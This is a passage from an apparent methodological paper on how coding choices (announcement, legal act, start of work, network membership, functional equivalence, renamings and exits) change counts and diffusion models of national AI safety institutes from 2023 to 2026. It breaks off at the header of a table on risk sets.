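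The number was about right by the time the article appeared. The United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and Germany had launched institutes, Australia and India had announced theirs, and the EU had its AI Office. That makes ten if announcements count and the EU is treated as a country. But a coder who follows the link will get a different list of ten, with Italy in place of India. The coder may also date them all to May 2024, which is more than two years too early for Germany.

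Other writers have lost the distinction between a member and an institute more gradually. The mission statement of November 2024 refers to "institutes and government mandated offices", which can include Kenya and Australia, although the members also describe all of these as "technical organisations". TIME's report on the meeting described the members as AI safety institutes from nine nations and the European Commission. In July 2026, two days after Kenya began consulting on whether to create an institute, the British institute wrote that the network "brings together Institutes globally" and counted Kenya's among them.

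Each of these sources may simply be repeating the membership list, even though they can look like independent confirmation of a Kenyan institute. The coder should check whether each source names the institute, its host, its director or a piece of its work. A source that just names the country in a list of ten is evidence only of membership.

### Membership as a separate variable

Dating adoption by network membership leaves almost no variation for a diffusion model to analyse. If the risk set is the eleven Seoul signatories and Kenya, the hazard is 10/12, or 83 per cent, in November 2024 and zero in every other month up to July 2026. All ten adoptions are tied, so the researcher can only explain why ten governments joined and two did not. If the researcher treats the EU as one case and drops its member states, there is no variation left to explain, because all nine remaining governments joined.

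The 83 per cent is also too high, because Kenya is in the risk set only because it joined. A fairer risk set would include every government that backed the ministerial statement at Seoul. That would be at least 25 governments, making the hazard at most 40 per cent.

Membership is a fair measure of admission to a diplomatic group, which is what a researcher studying alliances in AI policy would want. It would be better evidence of an institute if the network checked applicants against a published standard, as the global alliance of national human rights institutions does. Adan and colleagues proposed something close to this. Countries with an established institute or an equivalent would be core members with votes, and countries just starting their efforts would be associates. But these tiers would still reflect diplomacy as well as capacity, because the proposal also allowed associate status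 for countries that had substantial safety programmes but that the core members did not trust.

A record of who does the network's work would be more informative than a list of members. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint test, which examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, invented facts and performance across languages. In 2026 the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on an open problem in evaluation. Five of the ten members, but not Kenya or Australia, appear in at least one of these two groups. Absence from both does not prove that a member was inactive, since the network also produced joint guidance, but this record shows differences between governments that a membership list does not.

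Membership itself belongs on the other side of the equation, as a possible cause of adoption. A government with a seat may learn from the other institutes, or feel awkward about having nothing to send to meetings. Let M_i(t − 1) be 1 if government i was a member in the previous month and 0 if it was not, and let x_i(t) stand for its other circumstances. The hazard h_i(t) of founding a national institute can then follow the model

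log[h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))] = a + b·M_i(t − 1) + c·x_i(t).

A positive b means members are more likely than comparable non-members to found an institute. The one-month lag prevents the model from counting a seat gained after an institute was founded as a cause of its founding.

Governments may have joined the network because they were already planning an institute, and dating adoption by membership can't rule this out. France probably joined for this reason. In autumn 2024, before the network had met, CSIS thought France might name an institute at the Paris summit of February 2025, and France announced INESIA on 31 January 2025.

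The sample is also far too small to show that membership matters. If announcements count as adoption, and France's adoption is dated from the founding of INESIA, only five of the twelve governments had yet to adopt when the network met. Two of the three members among them have since adopted, France after 71 days and Australia after 369, while Kenya has not. Of the two non-members, Germany adopted after 564 days and Italy has not. Dating France from its earlier evaluation project removes it from the comparison and leaves one adopter out of two in each group. If Kenya's draft policy counts as an announcement and France is still dated from INESIA, all three members have adopted, which makes the network look decisive.

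## Renamed institutes and changed missions

The network still has its ten original members, but it and its two oldest institutes have changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. The network dropped "safety" and "institutes" from its name in December 2025. A coder therefore has to decide whether a government that has adopted an AI safety institute can later stop counting as an adopter.

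### Adoption as a permanent state

Most diffusion datasets do not allow a government to stop counting as an adopter. It leaves the risk set when it adopts and never returns, so the cumulative count can only rise. This causes few problems for laws that legislatures rarely repeal, but organisations often end. David Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), found that 62 per cent of the US agencies created after 1946 had ended by 1997.

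If adoption is coded as permanent, a government that closed its institute after a year looks the same in the data as one whose institute is still testing AI models. In the statistical model, the closed institute also still counts as an earlier adoption that might explain the next one.

The simplest remedy is to record an exit date beside the adoption date. If A(t) governments have adopted by time t and X(t) have exited, the number that still have an institute is

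N(t) = A(t) − X(t).

One pair of dates cannot describe a government that closes an institute and later opens another, however.

A researcher who wants to explain exits can treat exit as a second event with its own risk set, the governments that have an institute. If government i adopts in period T_i and exits in period E_i, the exit hazard is

q_i(t) = Pr(E_i = t | T_i < t, E_i ≥ t).

If a country counts as an adopter only while its institute is officially titled an AI safety institute, dropping the title counts as an exit. At the start of February 2025, six governments had a working body with that title: Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain dropped it that month, so the crude exit hazard (the share of remaining adopters that exited) was 1/6, or 17 per cent. The United States dropped it in June, when the hazard was 1/5, or 20 per cent.

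The other option is to record a status, such as "announced", "working" or "closed", for every government in every year. This can show when an institute declines without closing, and when it recovers. But it requires new evidence each year, which is hardest to find for institutes that have stopped publicizing their work.

### The American centre

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute and gave it new tasks in June 2025. The date of the second renaming is less certain. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced the term "artificial intelligence", and the renaming probably followed from that order. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new name on 12 October.

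NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still lists much of a safety institute's work among the centre's official tasks. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also examines rival countries' models for backdoors and covert influence, and tracks international competition.

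Other tasks have little to do with safety. The centre is supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international standards. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, starting with spreading AI through the American economy. Two others concerned the security of American AI, but none of the five mentioned testing models for dangerous capabilities.

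The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired that person within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director. The centre has also lost other staff. Its budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

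The centre still belongs to the Commerce Department, but the White House has gained influence over it. Reuters, citing another outlet, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, so a coder should keep the Commerce Department as the host and mark the White House role as reported.

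Testing continued after the first renaming. The centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the centre also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. The centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives.

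It is less clear how much of this work the centre still publishes. On 10 June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports, and in November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

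That wording is too strong because at least one assessment came out after the reported order. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The centre also published draft guidance on 24 November, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system. A ban covering only American models would fit all this evidence, but the reports do not establish that the order was limited in this way.

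Outsiders have few ways to check what the government tests in private. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework. The administration had reached an agreement in September with a nonprofit that had sued for information.

### The British institute

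Sources disagree about when Britain renamed its institute and why. The OECD dates the change to January 2025, while Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told Parliament on 24 February that he was renaming it. The UK government's register of organisations gives 14 February in its entry for the AI Safety Institute. That is the best date to use because the register records the change itself.

According to the UK government, Kyle said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the work did not centre on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The OECD instead describes a broader mandate covering both safety and security.

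Neither account matches the founding document, which listed bias and persuasion among the harms to society that the institute would evaluate. The mission now covered less on bias but more on crime, since Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. He was still concerned about losing control of AI, telling Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves". The institute also continued its research on society, and in December 2025 it published a study showing that training language models to be politically persuasive also made them less accurate.

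In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided the science department's functions among other departments, and the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July, and Civil Service World's *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* both report the move, and the UK government now describes the institute as "part of the Cabinet Office". Sources that place it in the science department are out of date, including the register's entry for the institute's old name, which still lists that department as the parent.

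Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time post as chief technology officer of the British institute at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The notice gives personal circumstances as the reason and does not mention a cut in the institute's work.

### Have the two founders exited?

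Whether a country still counts after its institute changes its name or mission depends on the qualifying rule, because a coder should use the same test for exit as for entry. The second row uses the strict definition drawn from the study by Araujo and colleagues. One of the four features in that definition is a mandate confined to advanced AI safety.

| Rule | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
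| Official name | Exit, February 2025 | Exit, June 2025 |
| All four features | No exit | Exit, June 2025 |
| Function | No exit | No exit, but less public evidence since mid-2026 |
| Legal continuity | No exit | No exit |

The case for counting a name change as an exit is that the name may be part of what spread. If governments founded institutes to resemble Britain and the United States, it matters that both countries later abandoned the title. By dropping the word "safety", the two countries also signaled something about their priorities to other governments.

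Other countries still adopted the name after both founders had dropped it. Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, and Malaysia announced one a year later. Translation can also hide a change of name. The German word *Sicherheit*, like the French *sécurité*, can mean either safety or security, so a German-speaking coder could translate the old and new British names identically and record no exit.

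Abbreviations can also mislead coders. Britain's institute is still abbreviated AISI, while the American centre and Canada's AI safety institute were both abbreviated CAISI. A coder who searches for "CAISI" could credit one country with the other's work.

Changes to the centre's work and independence are a better argument than its new name that the United States has exited in substance. The centre now promotes American technology as well as testing it, White House officials reportedly help to manage it, and the government has reportedly stopped it from publishing some results. An institute that cannot publish unwelcome findings about its own country's companies no longer gives the public independent information about them. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. If a coder requires all four features, the changed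 mandate alone counts as an exit, but it does not if the coder requires only three.

A rule based on function still counts the American centre, because it has government backing, evaluates advanced models and publishes technical guidance. When it was first renamed, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed its continued focus on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. If the centre stopped publishing test results entirely, it would be in the same position as the original institute in October 2024, which had not yet published any. A coder who treated that halt as an exit would also have to say that the United States had not yet adopted an institute in October 2024.

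The adopter is also the government rather than the centre. If the White House or another agency took over the testing, the centre might lose that function while the United States kept it.

Britain's case is easier because its institute is still a state body with its own researchers, and model evaluation remains one of its main tasks. NIST also lists work that the British and American bodies carried out jointly in 2026, before the second American renaming.

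Under a rule of legal continuity, neither Britain nor the United States has exited. The British register lists "changed name" as the reason for closing the old entry and links to the AI Security Institute as its successor. In the United States, NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* says that CAISI founded the international network in November 2024. CAISI did not get that name until seven months later, so NIST evidently regards it and the original institute as the same organisation. The rule also prevents coders from counting a renamed institute as a new adoption.

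The continuity rule could wrongly count an institute that has lost its staff and tasks. Neither institute was created by statute, so a minister could remove its staff and tasks without repealing a law. The British register can cause the opposite error. It lists the AI Safety Institute's status as "closed", so a program that collects only that field would record the end of an institute that is still operating.

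The network's renaming should not be counted as an exit by its ten members. Its membership stayed the same, and its first list of evaluation practices under the new name continued its earlier kind of work. NIST now describes the members as "government bodies" rather than institutes, which fits Kenya better than the old title did.

### Signs of exit

To code exits consistently, a researcher needs signs that someone outside the government can observe:

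- The government closes the institute without naming a successor.
- The institute has no evaluation staff of its own. Staff lists, budgets and job advertisements can show this.
- Nobody reports a new test. Companies' accounts of government testing count as reports.
- Its agreements for access to companies' models lapse, and no others replace them.
- The government removes model evaluation from the institute's official tasks.

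Closure should count as an exit on its own if no other state body takes over the work. Each of the other signs could be temporary or have a harmless explanation, so a cautious rule would require at least two of them to last 12 months. The exit date would be the month the second sign appeared. The 12-month threshold is a judgement, so a researcher should repeat the analysis with thresholds of six and 24 months.

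A change of name, director or department belongs in the data as a separate event. With those events in the notes, the yearly record for the two founders would look like this:

| End of year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Working | Announced |
| 2024 | Working | Working |
| 2025 | Working; new name, mission changed | Working; new name, broader mission |
| 2026 | Working; moved to the Cabinet Office | Working; second new name, no permanent director, reported limits on publication |

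The 2026 entry for the United States is provisional. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out after 16 June 2026, so a coder applying the 12-month rule could not record any lack of further tests by the centre as a sign of exit until mid-June 2027 at the earliest.

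## The adoption curve under each rule

By early December 2026, thirteen governments had announced an AI safety institute or a close equivalent. Ten had one in operation, and three had given one a formal legal basis. The network's last known list also had ten members, but one of them, Kenya, had no institute.

The table below gives each government's date under each rule. A government enters the functional column when a state-backed body, whatever its name, tests advanced AI models or designs the tests. A question mark in brackets marks a doubtful cell, "by" gives the latest possible date, and a dash means no known qualifying event.

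| Jurisdiction | Announcement | Legal act | Start of work | Network | Functional equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 26 Oct 2023 | – | 2 Nov 2023 (?) | 21 Nov 2024 | Early Jul 2023 (?) |
| United States | 1 Nov 2023 | – | 7 Feb 2024 (?) | 21 Nov 2024 | 7 Feb 2024 (?) |
| Japan | 21 Dec 2023 | – | 14 Feb 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | 14 Feb 2024 (?) |
| European Union | 24 Jan 2024 (?) | 24 Jan 2024 | 16 Jun 2024 (?) | 21 Nov 2024 | 16 Jun 2024 (?) |
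| Canada | 7 Apr 2024 | – | 12 Nov 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | 12 Nov 2024 |
| South Korea | 21 May 2024 | 26 Dec 2024 (?) | 27 Nov 2024 | 21 Nov 2024 | 27 Nov 2024 |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 | – | 22 May 2024 (?) | 21 Nov 2024 | Late 2023 (?) |
| India | 30 Jan 2025 | – | Unknown | – | Unknown |
| France | 31 Jan 2025 (?) | – | 31 Jan 2025 (?) | 21 Nov 2024 | 1 Jul 2024 (?) |
| China | Feb 2025 (?) | – | – | – | By Oct 2024 (?) |
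| Australia | 25 Nov 2025 | – | By 3 Sep 2026 (?) | 21 Nov 2024 | By 3 Sep 2026 (?) |
| Germany | 8 Jun 2026 | 8 Jun 2026 (?) | By early Aug 2026 (?) | – | By early Aug 2026 (?) |
| Malaysia | By 28 Jul 2026 (?) | – | Not yet | – | – |
| Kenya | Draft policy only | – | – | 21 Nov 2024 | – |
| Italy | – | – | – | – | – |

Four announcement dates are doubtful, including those for the EU, France and China. The EU's date is the day of the Commission's decision, but an earlier commitment is possible because negotiators had agreed on the AI Act the month before. For France, the table uses the date a minister opened a national institute, although CSIS reports that LNE and Inria announced their evaluation programme earlier, in May 2024. China is in the column because the state backs its association, although no known government text commits the state to an institute.

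Malaysia's date is 28 July 2026, before the minister's statement to parliament that November. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched AI Malaysia, the body that carries out the national AI plan, on that day, and MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026), a government web page, lists the Malaysia AI Safety Institute as part of AI Malaysia's work. July does not also count as the start of the institute's work, because Xinhua reported that the minister was still describing it as under development almost four months later. The headline of GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* could mislead a coder on this point. The permanent corporation in the headline is AI Malaysia, the institute's host, so its creation does not fill the legal cell either.

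The legal column leaves out policy papers and decisions made by a single ministry. For South Korea, it uses the date parliament voted on the law, not the date the law took effect in January 2026. Germany is included because its National Security Council made a formal decision, though the decision did not specify a legal form.

If adoption is dated from the start of work, Britain's date is when its institute launched, because the earlier taskforce belongs in the functional column. The American date is when a director was named, the EU's is when the safety unit opened, and Singapore's is when a centre that already had staff was designated. France's partner bodies were also at work before the inauguration. Australia's entry is based on one article, by Wählisch, that lists its institute as established. Germany's is based on a spokesperson's confirmation in August, which Pralle and colleagues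 report.

Most of the functional dates are doubtful because nobody announces that an existing agency has begun testing models. Britain's is the month the taskforce's team started work, and Singapore's is when the AI Verify programme turned to language models. France's is the opening of the evaluation centre, and China's is the month a think tank described two state-backed bodies as already evaluating models. Japan qualifies because designing tests is enough to meet the functional rule. The American, EU, Australian and German cells repeat the start-of-work date because there is no good evidence of an earlier one.

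### Counts at four dates

| Rule | End of 2023 | End of May 2024 | End of 2024 | Early December 2026 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 22 May 2024 |
| Legal act | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 26 December 2024 |
| Start of work | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | About 30 August 2024 |
| Network membership | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 21 November 2024 |
| Functional equivalent | 2 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 1 July 2024 |

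The median is the date by which half of a column's eventual adopters had adopted. If a column has an even number of adopters, the median is the midpoint between the two middle dates.

Some of the doubtful cells concern whether a government adopted an institute at all, rather than when. Leaving those cells out removes China from the announcement column, Germany from the legal act column, and Australia from the start-of-work and functional columns. The network column doesn't change. India could be added to both the start-of-work and functional columns if evidence of a working hub turned up.

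The total number of announcements rose fairly steadily, with three in the last ten weeks of 2023, four in 2024, four in 2025 and two in 2026. Britain was the first to announce and Malaysia the most recent. The curve lacks the slow start of a textbook S-curve because Britain, the United States and Japan all announced within eight weeks. No month had more than two announcements. South Korea and Singapore made theirs in May 2024, around the Seoul summit, and India and France made theirs in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. No government made an announcement in the 253 days between those pairs.

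Counting countries by when their institutes started work gives a curve more like an S, with one start in 2023, six in 2024, one in 2025 and probably two in 2026. Britain is again first. Germany is the latest, unless Australia opened within weeks of September 2026. The biggest monthly increase is again two, but in different months: February 2024 (the United States and Japan) and November 2024 (Canada and South Korea). Governments that announced at different times can look almost simultaneous under this rule. The United States announced its institute 50 days before Japan did but started work only seven days earlier.

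The curve under the functional rule starts earliest, with the British taskforce in July 2023, and rises fastest. It adds seven governments in 2024, including France and China, which count under the announcement rule only from 2025. It then stays flat until 2026, when Germany and probably Australia are added. Its largest monthly increases come from the same pairs of governments as under the start-of-work rule.

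The legal curve has only three steps, too few to show a shape. The EU comes first, then South Korea, then Germany. Britain, the United States and Japan do not appear. If South Korea's law is counted from the day it took effect rather than the day it passed, the total for the end of 2024 falls from two to one.

### Ten members and thirteen announcements

The network curve is a single step from zero to ten on 21 November 2024, so it doesn't show which member adopted first. The count was still ten when the AI Security Institute (2026) listed the members on 23 July 2026. In those twenty months, the number of governments that had announced an institute rose from seven to twelve, and Malaysia announced one five days after the list appeared. The six newcomers were France and Australia, which were already in the network, and India, China, Germany and Malaysia, which were not.

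The membership data shows the spread stopping in 2024, while the announcement data shows nearly half of the adoptions happening after that. The membership count may still rise, since Pralle and colleagues report that Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that its institute is meant to join the network. But the count would then record when Germany was admitted, which could be long after it decided to found an institute.

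In late February 2025, the network and announcement counts were both ten, but only eight governments were in both. The network also included Australia and Kenya, while the announcement column had India and China. In December 2026, ten governments have an institute at work and ten have a seat in the network, but Germany is only in the first group and Kenya only in the second. A coder checking one dataset against another therefore has to compare the names as well as the totals.

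### Changing one choice at a time

The announcement curve is a useful baseline because it has the most adopters and relatively few doubtful dates. The next table changes one coding choice at a time from this baseline. It includes both the mean and median dates because they respond very differently to these changes.

| Change to the baseline | Count, end of 2023 | Count, December 2026 | Shift in median, days | Shift in mean, days |
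|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out the EU | 3 | 12 | +126 | +24 |
| Date Singapore from June 2022 | 4 | 13 | −1 | −55 |
| Add Kenya from its network entry | 3 | 14 | +91 | +1 |
| Add Kenya from its draft policy of July 2026 | 3 | 14 | +126 | +45 |
| Leave out China | 3 | 12 | Less than 1 | About −9 |
| Let Britain and the United States exit when renamed | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

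Leaving out the EU moves the median adoption date four months later, mostly because of where a 253-day pause in adoptions happens to fall. Singapore is the seventh of the thirteen adopters, so its date is the median, and it was the last government to adopt before the pause. Removing any earlier adopter moves the median to the middle of the pause, so leaving out Canada would move it by the same amount as leaving out the EU.

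For Singapore, by contrast, the median understates the change. Singapore's adoption date moves 721 days earlier, the largest change to any single date in the table, and Singapore replaces Britain as the first adopter. Yet the median moves by only one day, because Singapore goes from the middle of the list to the front and South Korea, which announced a day before Singapore's previous date, takes its place in the middle. The mean moves by almost two months. With so few cases, a researcher should report the whole list of dates, since either summary can hide an important change.

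Allowing exits changes the final count most, reducing it by two. The adoption dates stay the same, but the median for the eleven governments still counted becomes 30 January 2025 because two of the earliest adopters are removed. This version is also inconsistent, because it removes Britain and the United States for losing a title but keeps the EU, France and China, which never had it.

Applying the name rule to both entry and exit avoids that inconsistency. By announcement date, the count then reaches seven in January 2025 with India, drops to five by June after Britain and the United States rename their institutes, and returns to seven with Australia and Malaysia. Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute would be the eighth if the coder accepts the longer title.

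Under a functional test, neither Britain nor the United States has clearly exited. The British institute lost access to new models for 17 days in autumn 2026, far short of the 12 months that a cautious exit rule would require. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a report that the White House had asked AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them.

The choice of dating rule matters more than any decision about a single country. Even the exits change the final count by only two. Compared with dating adoption by announcement, functional equivalence has the smallest effect, lowering the count by two and moving the median by 40 days. Using the start of work lowers the count by three and moves the median by about 100 days. Using network membership also lowers the count by three, but moves the median by 183 days. Requiring a legal act has the largest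 effect, removing ten of the thirteen adopters and moving the median by 218 days.

At the end of 2024, the count of adopting countries ranges from two to ten, depending on the rule. Most published counts date from around that time.

### Why the published totals disagree

The best-known total is eleven. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that the first institutes emerged in the United States and Britain in November 2023. Nine more "were pledged" at the Seoul summit, for Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia, Canada and the European Union. The eleven are exactly the endorsers of the Seoul Statement, so the implied rule treats endorsement as a promise to found an institute.

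The Statement contained no such promise. Of the nine, only South Korea committed to a new institute at the summit. Japan, the EU and Canada had acted earlier, Singapore acted the next day, and Australia, France, Germany and Italy had announced nothing that would count under the baseline rule. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* makes the same mistake when it states that the EU and other countries agreed at Seoul to create their own institutes.

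A German opinion article from March 2025 implies a total of nine. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute), Fox and Leicht (2025) wrote that more and more countries had founded institutes and that only Germany and Italy remained outside the international network. "Only" makes sense if the comparison is with the other nine Seoul signatories, which all had a seat in the network, although Australia had not yet announced an institute. That comparison excludes India and China, which had both acted by then.

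Seven governments had announced an institute by the end of May 2024: Britain, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. No other government announced one until January 2025, so every count made in the second half of 2024 should be compared with these seven. Each published count covers the same seven governments, with a few added or removed.

| Source | Total | Difference from the seven | Rule that fits |
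|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and colleagues, first wave | 3 | Without Canada, the EU, Singapore and South Korea | Shared features |
| The OECD site's *AI Safety Institutes* | 5 | Without the EU and South Korea | Official name, loosely applied |
| Centre for Future Generations | 6 | Without Canada and South Korea, with France | Enough public detail |
| Araujo and colleagues, wider group | 7 | Without South Korea, with France | Recognition by others |
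| CSIS, timeline | 7 | None | Announcement |
| Fox and Leicht | 9, implied | With Australia and France | Seoul signatories with their own seat |
| The network's list | 10 | With Australia, France and Kenya | Membership |
| Stanford HAI | 11 | With Australia, France, Germany and Italy | Endorsement of the Seoul Statement |
| Cavanaugh and Camilleri | 11, including Britain | With Australia, France, Germany and Italy | The same, through the press release they link to |

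South Korea accounts for much of the disagreement, because until late November 2024 it had promised an institute but not opened one. Of the ten countries in the agreement, the OECD site's article lists five as having an institute and four as yet to announce a dedicated body, and it leaves out South Korea. A rule that counts only opened institutes would not explain the omission, because the article counts Canada as established, and Canada's institute had not opened either.

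The brief from the Centre for Future Generations leaves out Canada for lack of detail, yet its funding section reports that Canada's institute had C$50 million over five years and calls its position stable. The brief gives less detail about Japan and France, whose funding it lists as unclear. Including Canada would bring the total to seven, with France in place of South Korea. The wider group in the study by Araujo and colleagues has the same members.

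The CSIS timeline matches the announcement column exactly because it separates institutes that had launched from those that governments had only planned. CSIS also expected more institutes because France, Kenya and Australia had joined the network. France and Australia have since announced institutes, while Kenya has only a draft policy.

Later reviews do not settle the matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives no number of institutes in its policy highlights, and its list of major policy events of 2025 omits the new institutes in France and India and the renaming of the British and American ones. Its count of national AI strategies comes with a warning that the results show "policy intent rather than actual progress", which applies equally to announced institutes.

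The 2025 review by All Tech Is Human is better designed than any single total because it separates governments with working institutes, those with institutes in development, and network members with no formal institute. Readers can therefore reconstruct more than one of the curves. Its historical account is less precise. It describes a second wave of institutes emerging in India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel, but Germany only decided to have one more than a year after the review. The institute Brazil announced at the Paris summit was to focus on environmental applications rather than on testing advanced models. The review gives no date or official commitment for Israel. Adding Brazil and Israel based on this description would raise the announcement count from thirteen to fifteen.

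## How the coding rule changes the explanation of spread

Researchers usually explain a set of adoption dates with a statistical model called event history analysis. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, brought this method into diffusion research to explain why 27 American states had set up lotteries by 1986. Earlier studies had mostly looked either at a state's own politics and economy or at what its neighbours did. Berry and Berry put both into one equation, so that the apparent influence of neighbours would shrink if they merely had similar politics and economies.

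### Where an adoption date enters the model

The lottery dataset has one row for each state in each year that it could still adopt a lottery. New Hampshire adopted first, in 1964, and has a single row, scored 1. Ohio adopted in 1974 and has ten rows scored 0 followed by one scored 1. A state that still had no lottery in 1986 has only zeros. About 3 per cent of the rows record an adoption.

For AI safety institutes, with months instead of years, the model is

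log[h_i(t) / (1 − h_i(t))] = a(t) + b·x_i(t) + r·Σ_j w_ij·A_j(t − 1).

- The left side is the hazard h_i(t) expressed as log odds, or *logit*. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log odds can take any value.
- a(t) is the time term. It captures whatever makes adoption more or less likely for everyone in month t.
- x_i(t) stands for government i's own traits, such as national income or the size of its AI industry, and b for their effects.
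- A_j(t − 1) is 1 if government j had adopted by the end of the previous month, and 0 if it had not.
- w_ij is the weight that government i gives to government j. Berry and Berry used 1 for states that share a border and 0 for the rest.
- r is the effect of this weighted sum, called *exposure*. If r is 0.69, each extra unit of exposure doubles the odds of adoption.

Berry and Berry used a probit model, which is similar to logit but based on the normal curve, and found that neighbouring states had a strong effect on adoption. For a state with poor finances in an election year, and average values otherwise, the predicted chance of adopting a lottery rose from 2 per cent when no neighbouring state had one to 30 per cent when six did.

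The time term a(t) matters because the number of earlier adopters can only grow. Without it, any general rise in the chance of adoption will look like an effect of exposure. Buckley and Westerland (2004) complained in *Duration Dependence, Functional Form, and Corrected Standard Errors* that diffusion researchers largely ignored this problem, and used the lottery data to show how to handle it.

Each adoption date enters the equation twice. If Canada adopts in April 2024, its row for that month is scored 1 and its series ends. From May, A_j for Canada is also 1 in the rows of every government that has not yet adopted. A wrong date therefore distorts the outcome for that country and the measured exposure of many other governments.

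Even the data on state lotteries have this problem. Berry and Berry list seven states with lotteries by the end of 1973, including New York and Pennsylvania. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa 2025) uses a newer database and lists only five for the same period, omitting New York and Pennsylvania. New Jersey, which adopted its lottery in 1971, therefore has one neighbour that adopted earlier, New York, on the first list and none on the second.

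### Exposure under four dating rules

The table shows how many governments had adopted in an earlier month when each government adopted. It keeps the EU as a separate case.

| Government | Announcement | Start of work | Functional equivalent | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| European Union | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Canada | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
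| South Korea | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Singapore | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| India | 7 | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| France | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| China | 9 | – | At most 6 | – |
| Australia | 10 | 8 or 9 | 9 or 10 | 0 |
| Germany | 11 | 8 or 9 | 9 or 10 | – |
| Malaysia | 12 | – | – | – |
| Kenya | – | – | – | 0 |

No member has a predecessor under the network membership rule, because all ten joined at the same time. The other three rules spread the adoptions out over time, but which members could have influenced which others depends on the rule. Singapore, for example, has five predecessors by announcement, three by start of work and one by function.

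The length of the period matters too. Berry and Berry used years because much of their data on the states was annual, and data on national income or research spending are usually annual too. With yearly data, the British, American and Japanese announcements would all be tied in 2023.

Even with monthly dates, the exposure term can fail if every earlier adopter has the same weight, because all governments still at risk in a given month then have the same exposure. France and India had seven predecessors in January 2025, as did Italy, Brazil and every other government that had not adopted. Exposure then depends only on the date, and the researcher can separate it from a(t) only by assuming that a(t) has a particular shape, such as a straight line. To estimate the influence of other governments, the researcher needs weights that make some governments more exposed than others in the same month.

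### The same dates with two risk sets

Suppose the members of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, pay attention only to each other, and nobody else pays attention to anyone. A G7 member counts as exposed once another member has adopted an institute. The EU takes part in G7 meetings but is not one of the seven, so it is an outsider here.

The researcher also has to decide which governments could have adopted an institute. One choice is the 28 countries and the EU that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from the November 2023 summit. Another is all 193 UN members plus the EU.

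The next table counts adoptions and government-months at risk from the month after the first adoption to November 2026. It assumes that work started in Germany and Australia in August 2026 and has not started in India. The last column gives the r that a logit model would return with this yes-or-no exposure as its only variable.

| Dating rule | Risk set | Exposed | Not exposed | Ratio of hazards | r |
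|---|---|---|---|---|---|
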